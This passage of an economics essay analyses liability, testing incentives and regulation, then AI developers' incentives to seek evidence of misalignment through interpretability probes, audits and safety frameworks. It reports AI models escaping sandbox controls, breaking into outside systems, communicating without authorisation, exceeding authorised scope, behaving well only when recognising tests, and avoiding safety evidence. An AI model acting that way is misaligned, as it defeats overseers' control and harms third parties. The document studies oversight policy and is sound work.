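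### Why the company launches too early

Suppose that π and β are both $10 million, *l* is $50 million and *L* is $500 million. If the company had to decide without further tests, it would break even on launching at a 20% chance of harm, because 20% of $50 million is $10 million, while society would break even at a 2% chance.

Neither would normally stop testing at the break-even point, since further tests might still change the decision. How far past that point they would go depends on what the tests cost and how informative they are. Suppose testing costs 1 a month, and each month the score moves by 1 in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The model then gives the following thresholds, expressed as the chance that the battery is hazardous.

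| | Launches at | Abandons at |
|---|---|---|
| Company facing a penalty of 50 | 5.5% | 63% |
| Society | 0.4% | 29% |

A company that starts with a 5% suspicion is already below its launch threshold, so it launches without testing. It expects to earn 7.5, but the expected loss to society is 15. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would test for about four months on average and launch 84% of the time, and society would gain about 2.7.

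Poggi and Strulovici prove that even the highest flat penalty leads to launches on too little evidence whenever

*l*/π < *L*/β.

The penalty is therefore smaller relative to the company's profit than the harm is relative to society's benefit. If *p* is the chance that the battery is hazardous, an immediate launch is worth 10 − 50*p* to the company and 10 − 500*p* to society. Society's payoff is the company's payoff minus 9, all multiplied by 10. Both changes make more testing worthwhile for society than for the company. Multiplying by 10 raises the stakes relative to the cost of testing. Subtracting 9 favours testing because an immediate launch incurs that loss for certain, while further testing might lead the company to abandon the battery and avoid it.

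The result can hold even when the public gains more from the product than the company does. If β were 50, society would break even at a 10% chance of harm, which is below the company's 20%. But if β were 200, society would break even at 40%, so the condition would fail and the proof would not rule out an overly cautious company.

### Companies that suspect their own products

The more a company suspects its battery, the more evidence it gathers before launching. With the flat penalty of 50, every company that launches after testing does so at a 5.5% chance of harm. A company that starts at 10% gets there when its score has fallen by 1.3, and one that starts at 20% needs a fall of 2.9. (A company that starts above 63% abandons the battery without testing.)

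This pattern also holds when the penalty varies with the evidence. If a company knew that its battery was safe, further tests would only cost it money. So if it keeps testing, it must be because the tests would help if the battery were hazardous, and the more likely the company thinks a hazard is, the more reason it has to continue. By contrast, a worrying complaint made the heater company, which had to recall any faulty heaters, less willing to investigate. The battery company can abandon its product before anyone is hurt, and testing helps it avoid a penalty.

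The pattern depends on companies paying the penalty only if there are fires. Poggi and Strulovici give an example in which companies instead pay a fee at launch, whether or not the product does damage, and the size of the fee depends on their evidence. A company that knows its product is safe finds it easier to produce reassuring results, so it may test for longer in return for a lower fee, while a company with a hazardous product launches with less evidence and pays more.

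### A penalty that falls with the evidence

Poggi and Strulovici show that a regulator can publish a single schedule that sets a penalty for each score and achieve the same outcome as if it had offered each company a contract before testing. In those contracts, the required evidence and the penalty would both depend on how suspicious the company says it is of its product. Such contracts would be hard to organise, because a company may not know before testing whether it will ever launch the product.

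The schedule gives each score at which some company would launch under the contracts the penalty that the contract specified, and it gives all other scores the maximum penalty. A company choosing its score from the schedule has the same worthwhile options as one choosing a contract, so it makes the same choice. Two contracts that require the same score must already carry the same penalty, because otherwise companies would lie about their suspicions to get the lower one.

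The schedule can also make a company test more than the highest flat penalty would. Suppose the battery company starts with a 5% suspicion. The regulator sets the penalty at 50 but lowers it to just under 10 if the score has fallen by 1.9, which is enough to reduce a 5% suspicion to 2%. The company then prefers to test before launching. It launches about 38% of hazardous batteries instead of all of them, and society's average loss falls from 15 to about 1.8. A flat penalty of 10 would not work, because the company could pay it without running any tests.

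Poggi and Strulovici prove that such a falling schedule can achieve any set of launch thresholds stricter than those under the maximum flat penalty, as long as more suspicious companies face stricter thresholds. However, they allow negative penalties, meaning payments to the company, and in the battery example the payment would be absurdly large. To make the company wait until the chance of harm falls to 0.4%, as society would, the regulator would have to promise to pay it about $800 million if the battery caused fires, even though the fires would do only $500 million of harm.

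The sum is so large because a small cap limits how much penalty the regulator can offer to waive. A company that launches at once expects to pay only 2.5 in penalties, so even waiving the whole penalty can't persuade it to spend more than 2.5 on tests, while the best amount for society is about 4. Without rewards, the strictest threshold the regulator can achieve is about 1.8%. A penalty that falls with proof of testing helps, but it can't replace most of the incentive that the cap removes.

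### Approval before the launch

An agency that can forbid a product launch can act before anyone is harmed, and it doesn't depend on the company being able to pay for the harm. In the United States, a 1938 law required drug makers to submit safety data before selling a drug, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent, killed about 106 people. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies how such a rule affects research. In its model, the company pays for the tests and earns the same amount from approval whether or not the drug is safe. The agency sees the results, pays nothing for them and decides whether to approve the drug.

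To see the problem this creates, suppose a safe battery is also worth 40 more to customers than they pay for it, so β is 50. The company has no liability, the initial chance of a hazard is 20%, and the testing costs are the same as before.

| The agency approves at | The company gives up at | Hazardous batteries approved | Safe batteries abandoned | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
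| 8% | 76% | 33% | 5% | 6.3 |
| 2% | 64% | 7% | 13% | 24.6 |
| 0.4% | 44% | 1% | 32% | 21.9 |
| *Society controls both: 0.5%* | *94%* | *2%* | *1%* | *30.0* |

A stricter standard requires more tests, so after bad results the company is quicker to decide that approval isn't worth pursuing. At the 0.4% standard it abandons nearly a third of safe batteries, while a planner with almost the same standard would abandon about 1%. The company gives up sooner because it pays for all the testing but receives only 10 of the 50 that a safe battery is worth. If the agency required the chance of harm to be at most 0.01%, the company would give up without running any tests.

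An agency that cares only about customers should therefore announce a fairly lenient standard. Customers gain 21.2 on average if it approves at a 2% chance of harm and 20.8 if it approves at 0.4%. But once tests have lowered the chance of harm to 2%, the agency is tempted to ask for more, because the stricter standard would then raise customers' expected gain from 30 to about 37. A company that foresees this will give up sooner. Henry and Ottaviani find that both the agency and the company do better if the agency can commit to its standard in advance. They suggest that American drug regulation came closer to this after 1962, when Congress strengthened the Food and Drug Administration's control over trials in response to the birth defects caused by thalidomide.

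Henry and Ottaviani also consider a weaker agency that must accept or reject a company's single application and cannot ask for more research. It approves whenever customers would at least break even, which in the example is at 8%. This agency does badly in the table because testing is cheap. Once testing is expensive enough, they show that it is better for society than a committed agency, because the company gives up less often and useful products arrive sooner. The committed agency is better when tests are free and delay does no harm.

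### Adding withdrawal and liability

Approval is rarely final, and companies and regulators keep learning about a product once people use it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds this second stage, in which further bad news can lead to withdrawal. It compares liability, a regulator's power to order withdrawal, and approval combined with that power.

They find that the company may test too much or too little under an approval rule, depending on how much other people gain from a safe product. Suppose the battery is worth nothing to customers beyond its price, as in the original example, and the agency approves it once the chance of harm falls to 0.4%. The company then keeps testing until the chance of harm reaches 44%, though stopping at 29% would be best for society. The company is hoping for a lucky run of results and has little to lose if it launches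 a hazardous battery. When customers gain 40 from a safe battery, the company still stops at 44%, but continuing until 94% would be best for society.

Liability can correct the first problem. If the company had to pay the full 500, it would abandon the battery at 29%, as society would. But if its liability were capped at 50, it would continue until about 42%. At a 0.4% chance of harm, a penalty of 50 costs the company 0.2 on average, so it barely affects the decision.

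Henry and colleagues therefore recommend combining approval with liability when other people gain little from the product, and lenient approval standards with no liability when other people gain a lot. In the second case, the company already has too little reason to do research. If liability is set so that the company withdraws such a product at the right time, the company gains less than society from a safe product and loses less from a hazardous one. Information is then worth less to the company than to society, so the company tests too little and launches too early.

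The power to order withdrawal can have the different side effect of delaying launches. A company that expects the agency to remove its product after enough bad news may first gather more favourable evidence, to keep the product on sale for longer. Henry and colleagues find that when tests are cheap, the power to order withdrawal leads to later launches than liability would, even if both lead to withdrawal at the same point.

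The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that approval of a medical device protected its maker from lawsuits, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it held that approval of a drug did not. In Henry and colleagues' model, such protection is justified only when the benefits to other people are large. They point out that aircraft rely more on approval and less on liability than ordinary products do, and drugs more so still, which is the order they would expect from the size of those benefits. This is weak evidence for the model, because it covers only three industries and the economists ranked them by their own judgment.

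If companies fear that an agency will reverse its decisions, a promise not to might help. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines when a regulator should commit to leaving an earlier decision alone, given that some information appears only after the activity begins and undoing the activity is expensive.

### What the court has to see

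In Poggi and Strulovici's model, if there are fires, the regulator sees the score the company had at launch, whereas a real court sees the documents the company kept. Suppose a company runs five small fire tests on a hazardous battery. If each has a 20% chance of looking reassuring by luck, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. If the company can hide the other results, a penalty that falls with evidence of safety rewards it for repeating tests until it gets a result it likes.

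Henry and Ottaviani's results still hold when the company sees the evidence first, provided that the company can prove what it found and the agency knows how long the research lasted. A company that reports one good month of results from a year of research should have to explain what it did in the other eleven months. A regulator could require companies to register each test before starting it, although preliminary tests might escape such a rule.

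A penalty that falls with proof of testing also requires courts to treat careful investigation as a reason for leniency. Viscusi's mock jurors punished a car maker more heavily for having studied the risk. A company that expected such jurors would not believe its test results would reduce the penalty, even if a published schedule promised a reduction.

Even with perfect records, the penalty has no effect if nobody traces the fires to the battery. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who escape detection from those who can't pay, two groups that earlier work had treated as one. If courts catch a rich company one time in five, they can restore its incentive by multiplying the penalty by five, but this doesn't work on a company that already stands to lose everything it has. If the battery company has only a one in five chance of paying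 its 50, it expects to lose at most 10, and it will launch however hazardous it thinks the battery is. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the battery is hazardous, it expects to pay 0.5, so no reduction in the penalty can persuade it to spend more than that on tests.

Some disasters might leave no company to sue, no working court or no surviving victims. A penalty due only after such a disaster gives a company no incentive to look for the hazards that could cause it, even if proof of testing would reduce the penalty.

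### Compulsory insurance and other replies

The usual remedy for the judgment-proof problem is to make companies insure against harm they couldn't pay for. Suppose the battery company must buy cover for the full 500, and its insurer can see the test results. A fair premium is 25 at a 5% chance of harm, which is more than the company's profit of 10, but only 2 at a 0.4% chance. The company's profit after the premium then equals the launch's value to society, so the company tests until it reaches society's threshold.

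The company would not buy this policy voluntarily. At a 0.4% chance of harm, its own expected loss is only 0.2, so nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm that its victims would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that judgment-proof parties who are indifferent to risk never choose to insure, and that cautious ones may not either.

Compulsory insurance can make things worse if the insurer can't see the evidence. The insurer must then charge every battery maker the same premium, and a fully insured company gains nothing from learning that its battery is hazardous. Shavell similarly finds that a fully insured party takes no precautions if insurers can't observe them, although without insurance it would have taken some to protect its own assets.

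The law could instead bar companies with too few assets from selling batteries. A requirement to hold 500 would exclude the battery company even though it could easily pay a premium of 2. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that asset and insurance requirements may each keep out some parties with few assets who ought to take part. His earlier article considers other remedies. Courts could hold a parent company responsible, which works if the parent has money and can control its subsidiary. Prison can deter managers whose company has little to lose, but it is expensive. Safety regulation can require precautions directly, but a company that obeys the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

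Nuclear power is the main precedent for compulsory insurance against very large accidents. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents up to a cap well above what they could pay, and would have to carry insurance up to that cap. The cap would keep premiums affordable, and Trout argues that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful.

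Trout expects insurers to inspect their customers and pay for safety research, as nuclear insurers do. One reason is that they would have to pool their money to cover such losses, and so would not compete. This matters for search effort because an insurer with no past accidents to learn from must investigate how one might happen. But the nuclear comparison shows only that insurers can do such work for a technology whose failures engineers understand fairly well.

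Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. He recommends a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer or a mutual that they own. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says that it did not fund the research. Either kind of insurer would need access to developers' unfavourable test results to be able to charge less to those that had looked harder for hazards.

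## What a finding about a model's internals can cost an AI developer

When the heater company found a faulty thermostat, it knew what the defect was and what a recall would cost, but an AI developer that finds signs of deception inside a model may not know what it has found or what responding would cost. The finding could be wrong, the developer's policy may not specify a response, and a court could later treat the written record as proof that the developer knew of a danger.

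### What developers can read inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and computes its answer from them. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that go with a particular idea or behaviour. One of their simplest tools is a *probe*, a small statistical classifier. Researchers train it on the activations behind, say, honest and dishonest answers, then use it to score the activations behind new answers.

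*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested such probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The test scenarios included some in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an exam. When the researchers set the probe to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

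When deception is rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false. Suppose one reply in a thousand is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of honest replies. In a million replies, it will correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 9,990, so fewer than one alarm in eleven is real. A single alarm is therefore enough reason to read the reply, but hardly enough to stop training a model. Researchers also measured the probe's rates on deception they had arranged and could label, so nobody can calculate in the same way how often a probe would miss an aim that nobody knows about.

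Developers still have a reason to look inside models, because tests of behaviour are becoming less informative. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass that test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model. The card describes internal representations of fake or suspicious content that grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed some of these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising that the situation was artificial. The method can't show how the model would behave in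 every real situation, and suppressing a representation may have side effects. Anthropic disclosed the finding when it released the model, so the finding didn't cause a long delay.

Planting a hidden aim in a model gives a better test of whether investigators can find one. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams that did not know about the aim to investigate the model. Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

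The successful teams combined interpretability with searches of the training data and tests of behaviour, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. The exercise also involved only one model, which did have a hidden aim, so it doesn't show how often a similar investigation would report a hidden aim in a model that has none. A developer deciding whether to pause would want to know this false alarm rate.

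### What developers have promised to do about a finding

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary. The frameworks contain the closest thing AI developers have to the heater company's duty to recall, but a model's capabilities usually trigger the obligations, and its apparent goals do so much less often.

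In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2025 policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and committed Anthropic to pause if necessary. Evidence of misalignment had a smaller role. Once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned aims and explaining how it had reduced them.

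Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed that threshold. In February, it announced on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, because it had separately promised to write one.

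Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He thinks some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

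Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose misalignment risks significantly greater than those of any model it has publicly analysed. An interpretability result could contribute to the determination, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which could be long after a researcher first sees something odd. Publishing an analysis also costs much less than pausing would.

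Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research on a very large scale. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can itself make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good. In other circumstances, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. So if a rival is close behind and has weak protections, Anthropic would have to explain itself after an alarming finding, but it would not have to stop development.

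In its policy, Anthropic plans systematic assessments of its models' behaviour that make meaningful use of interpretability, and it promises to publish noteworthy findings. The policy does not require a delay in response to any particular finding about a model's internals.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already impose, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

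Anthropic has used this power often, revising the policy four times in the five months after the February rewrite, mostly in small ways. In July, for example, it redefined the threshold for automated research. A model that makes research dramatically faster does not cross the new threshold if other factors slow progress by as much, because overall progress is not accelerating. The change is defensible, but it means some evidence that might have put a model over the threshold in June no longer would.

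Other parts of the policy make a finding harder to hide. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. Outside reviewers may publish their criticisms. However, Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if the trust asks for one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model above the research threshold. These measures correspond to a higher chance, in the heater model, that someone other than management will reveal a known fault.

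OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Under this scheme, evidence that a model has bad aims matters mainly when the model is also very capable.

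It isn't always clear when a developer must add safeguards. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. Both sides were interpreting the same document, and OpenAI, which would have to pay for the safeguards, was also deciding what the document required.

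A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate. It objects that OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that they work, so the framework isn't "much of a commitment". According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, though it promises to be cautious. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

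The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to addressing misalignment because it covers whether a model can reason well enough about its own situation to undermine human control. This criterion still concerns ability, which a model could have without any tendency to use it. A model could also have an unwanted aim but too little ability to pursue it.

| Framework | What sets off a step | The step | Who decides |
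|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Misalignment risks well above those it has already analysed | Publish an analysis within 30 days | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A dangerous capability rated High or Critical | Safeguards before release or during development | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Reasoning that could let a model undermine human control | Extra safeguards and a review of the case for safety | Google's internal governance bodies |

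Each company can rewrite its own framework, so a developer that dislikes an obligation may be able to change it before or after the finding. This makes *K*, the cost of doing what a trigger requires, harder to estimate than it was for the heaters.

### What the law attaches to a finding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these voluntary promises legally binding. A large developer of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps its compliance documents for such laws separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaching the policy would not automatically break the law.

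SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. One type, very close to what interpretability researchers look for, is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer therefore doesn't have to report a lie that a probe detects in a staged test of honesty, but may have to report one the model tells during ordinary work to escape monitoring. Internal evidence of a hidden aim that the model has never acted on would probably not qualify, because the definition requires the model to have used deception.

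New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have determined that it occurred. In both states, the reporting period thus begins when the developer learns of the incident. How much Illinois's audit law, SB 315, matters for internal findings will depend on what auditors examine. An audit of whether a company followed its own procedures might never examine a model's internals.

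Employees can also bring a finding to the authorities. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), California and Connecticut forbid a developer from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A researcher who reports an alarming reading that management ignored therefore has some protection, although it is debatable whether one ambiguous reading is a specific and substantial danger.

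The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. *The Law of Stop* puts the reporting deadlines at two to fifteen days, depending on the type of incident. Under an accompanying voluntary code of practice, signatories should continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks, including loss of human control, are acceptable. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a developer to stop because of what it finds. The developer first judges what is acceptable, but the European Commission can question that judgment and can fine companies that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

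The EU's new product liability directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software such as AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that a defect caused the harm. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury and damage to private property, so it would leave out many of the losses that a misaligned model might cause a business.

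A developer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the developer controlled the product. In a 1997 case about the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the state of knowledge means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what was usual in its industry.

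As with the heater company's defence, published research counts against a developer even if the developer never used it. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that a model's hidden aim was undiscoverable if a published interpretability method would have revealed it. Updating a model after release can also extend the period during which the developer has to keep up with the science. Member states may withdraw the defence for certain products, so its availability can vary between countries.

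The directive also makes it risky to withhold records. If a victim has a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that keeps no interpretability records can't be ordered to produce them, but it may then have little evidence that it looked for hazards and found none.

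### The report as evidence

Several researchers have warned that safety findings could become evidence against the developer that made them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) give the most direct warning in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They recommend that developers pay outsiders to check whether they keep their promises, but caution that a review could help prove negligence if it reveals that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly.

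Homewood and colleagues give this as one reason employees might censor themselves when talking to reviewers, along with fear of retaliation, the wish to protect their pay, and loyalty to a group that expects to profit from a release. They suggest private interviews, anonymous reporting and bonuses for compliance. They also note that in many countries a law firm conducting the review could keep the findings privileged. The same arrangement discouraged written reports after computer break-ins.

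*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in product cases already accept a company's internal safety reports as proof of what it knew. It compares AI developers with the owners of two American tugboats that lost barges in a storm. The owners were liable because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though many tugs didn't carry radios. A developer that ignores warnings in its own safety logs is arguably in a weaker legal position than the tug owners, who never received the warnings.

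The same article cites authority for treating sellers as if they knew what reasonable testing would reveal, so a developer that kept no logs would not necessarily escape liability. It is harder to say whether reasonable testing includes interpretability. Radios on tugboats were cheap and did one well-understood job. A probe that gives ten false alarms for every true one is much less reliable than the weather reports those radios received. A court might reasonably excuse a developer for not relying on such a probe, though perhaps not for failing to investigate further.

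Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that companies in dangerous industries have an incentive to suppress written evidence of hazards unless the law requires them to keep it. They quote a legal guide that warns companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side in court, and cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the case over fires in the Ford Pinto. Their closest AI example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Casper and colleagues attribute the lack of a report to public relations, so the case doesn't show a company staying silent for fear of lawsuits.

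Trout and colleagues similarly worry that companies will suppress the results of investigations into AI accidents to avoid creating evidence of negligence. These warnings are plausible, given what happened with cybersecurity reports, but they extrapolate from other industries. They aren't evidence that any AI developer has cancelled an interpretability study because its lawyers advised it to, and outsiders would find such a decision very hard to detect.

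The proposed remedies differ over how much to protect developers. Casper and colleagues would require developers to document risk assessments and would let courts compare their records with those of competitors, so that having no record would look bad. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a limited safe harbour for good-faith safety research and audits, provided that auditors follow established good practice and victims still have a remedy. They also want auditors to have secure access to model internals, training processes and staff. They concede that audits cannot yet rule out serious deception by the company being audited, so for now an auditor might see only the internal findings that a developer chose to keep.

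### What pauses have cost, and what caused them

In the summer of 2026, developers began to stop work for safety reasons on a scale that gives some idea of the cost. In July, several OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and mentions unauthorised communication between models.

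OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also paused some *reinforcement learning* for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that new monitoring, now required for OpenAI's most capable training runs, increases the computing they need by roughly 20%. For a hypothetical run that would otherwise use $500 million of computing, that is an extra $100 million.

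OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these steps to the incident and to preliminary evidence, from a test, that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had not been monitoring the escaped model. OpenAI added the safeguards after other people's systems had been damaged, when *K* included repairs and bad publicity as well as delay.

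In September OpenAI went further and paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributes the pause to a model that got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's models had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was again responding to its models' behaviour.

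OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the heater company's position before it sells anything. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but held it back after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests, as Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI appears to have looked for misalignment, found it and given up a product launch as a result. The reported finding concerned the model's behaviour in the tests, and the report relies on a newspaper's account of internal decisions, so it's hard to know what other evidence OpenAI considered.

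After Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, it stopped external tests of that kind. In August it said it had also paused riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic took the larger step of pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. It is also delaying the training of its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its policy allowed this but did not require it, because the reported reason, a general concern about pace, is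 not one of the two situations in which it had promised to delay. Developers can evidently make large sacrifices that their policies do not require.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it, and on whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. No developer is publicly known to have paused training or withheld a model because of an interpretability finding alone. The costs developers faced in 2026 show what a pause involves, but they resulted from break-ins, capability tests and visible misbehaviour. These are much easier to explain to a board, a regulator or a customer than a pattern in a model's activations.

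## What the models predict for AI developers

No interpretability finding has yet stopped a developer, perhaps because such findings are rare or the methods are too weak to produce them. Another possible reason is that developers look least where a finding would hurt them most. The heater model describes how developers would behave in that case, and outsiders could check some of its predictions. Except where a named author makes them, the predictions here are inferences from the model, not findings about any company.

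### An AI developer in the heater model

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 5% chance of having a hidden aim. All figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. If the aim exists and the developer misses it, the total harm is 10,000, of which the developer bears 400, or 4%. The developer has promised that if it finds such an aim, it will pause the release for three months and retrain the model, which prevents all the harm. Retraining costs 100. The pause costs the developer 600 in profit, of which 400 goes to rivals when customers switch and 200 goes to no one.

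The obligation cost, *K*, is therefore 700 for the developer but 300 for society. A unit of detection is worth 0.05 × (400 − 700) = −15 to the developer and 0.05 × (10,000 − 300) = 485 to society.

More than half of the developer's *K* comes from rivals that carry on while it pauses. If it lost no customers by pausing, its *K* would be 300 and detection would be worth 5 to it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that a company loses more by being cautious when being first to market is valuable. But they add that later entrants often do better, partly because they can build on the leader's research. They also note that a company far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed, so we should expect a clear leader to search harder than a company with rivals close behind.

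*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested AI models, not companies, but it roughly illustrates how the consequences of finding a hazard can affect the decision to look for one. Four models decided whether to inspect safety evidence. All four always inspected when inspection was free and created no obligation. When a bad result would oblige them to fix the problem and might delay or cancel the deployment, OpenAI's o3 inspected only 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still always inspected. When the threat of cancellation was removed but the duty to fix the problem remained, o3 inspected 86% of the time.

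The paper treats this as evidence against strategic ignorance, because the duty itself did little to deter the AI models from inspecting. But in the heater model, a duty deters inspection only through its cost, so o3 behaved much as that model predicts. Charging for the evidence had a larger effect, reducing inspection to between 18% and 72%.

The share of the harm that the developer bears, λ, depends on whom the hidden aim would hurt. A model that sabotaged its developer's research might do 2,000 of harm, 80% of it to the developer. Detection would then be worth 0.05 × (1,600 − 700) = 45 to the developer, even with the promise to pause. We should therefore expect developers to look harder for aims that would damage them than for aims that would mostly damage other people.

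A developer would probably bear only a small share of the losses from a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe causing about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. If the total loss were $3 trillion, even a developer that could pay for all the direct damage would bear only about 3% of the total.

Contracts may reduce the share further. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, claims in a model bill that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to businesses that can do little to test the AI models. The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which would raise λ, but only as far as developers could pay.

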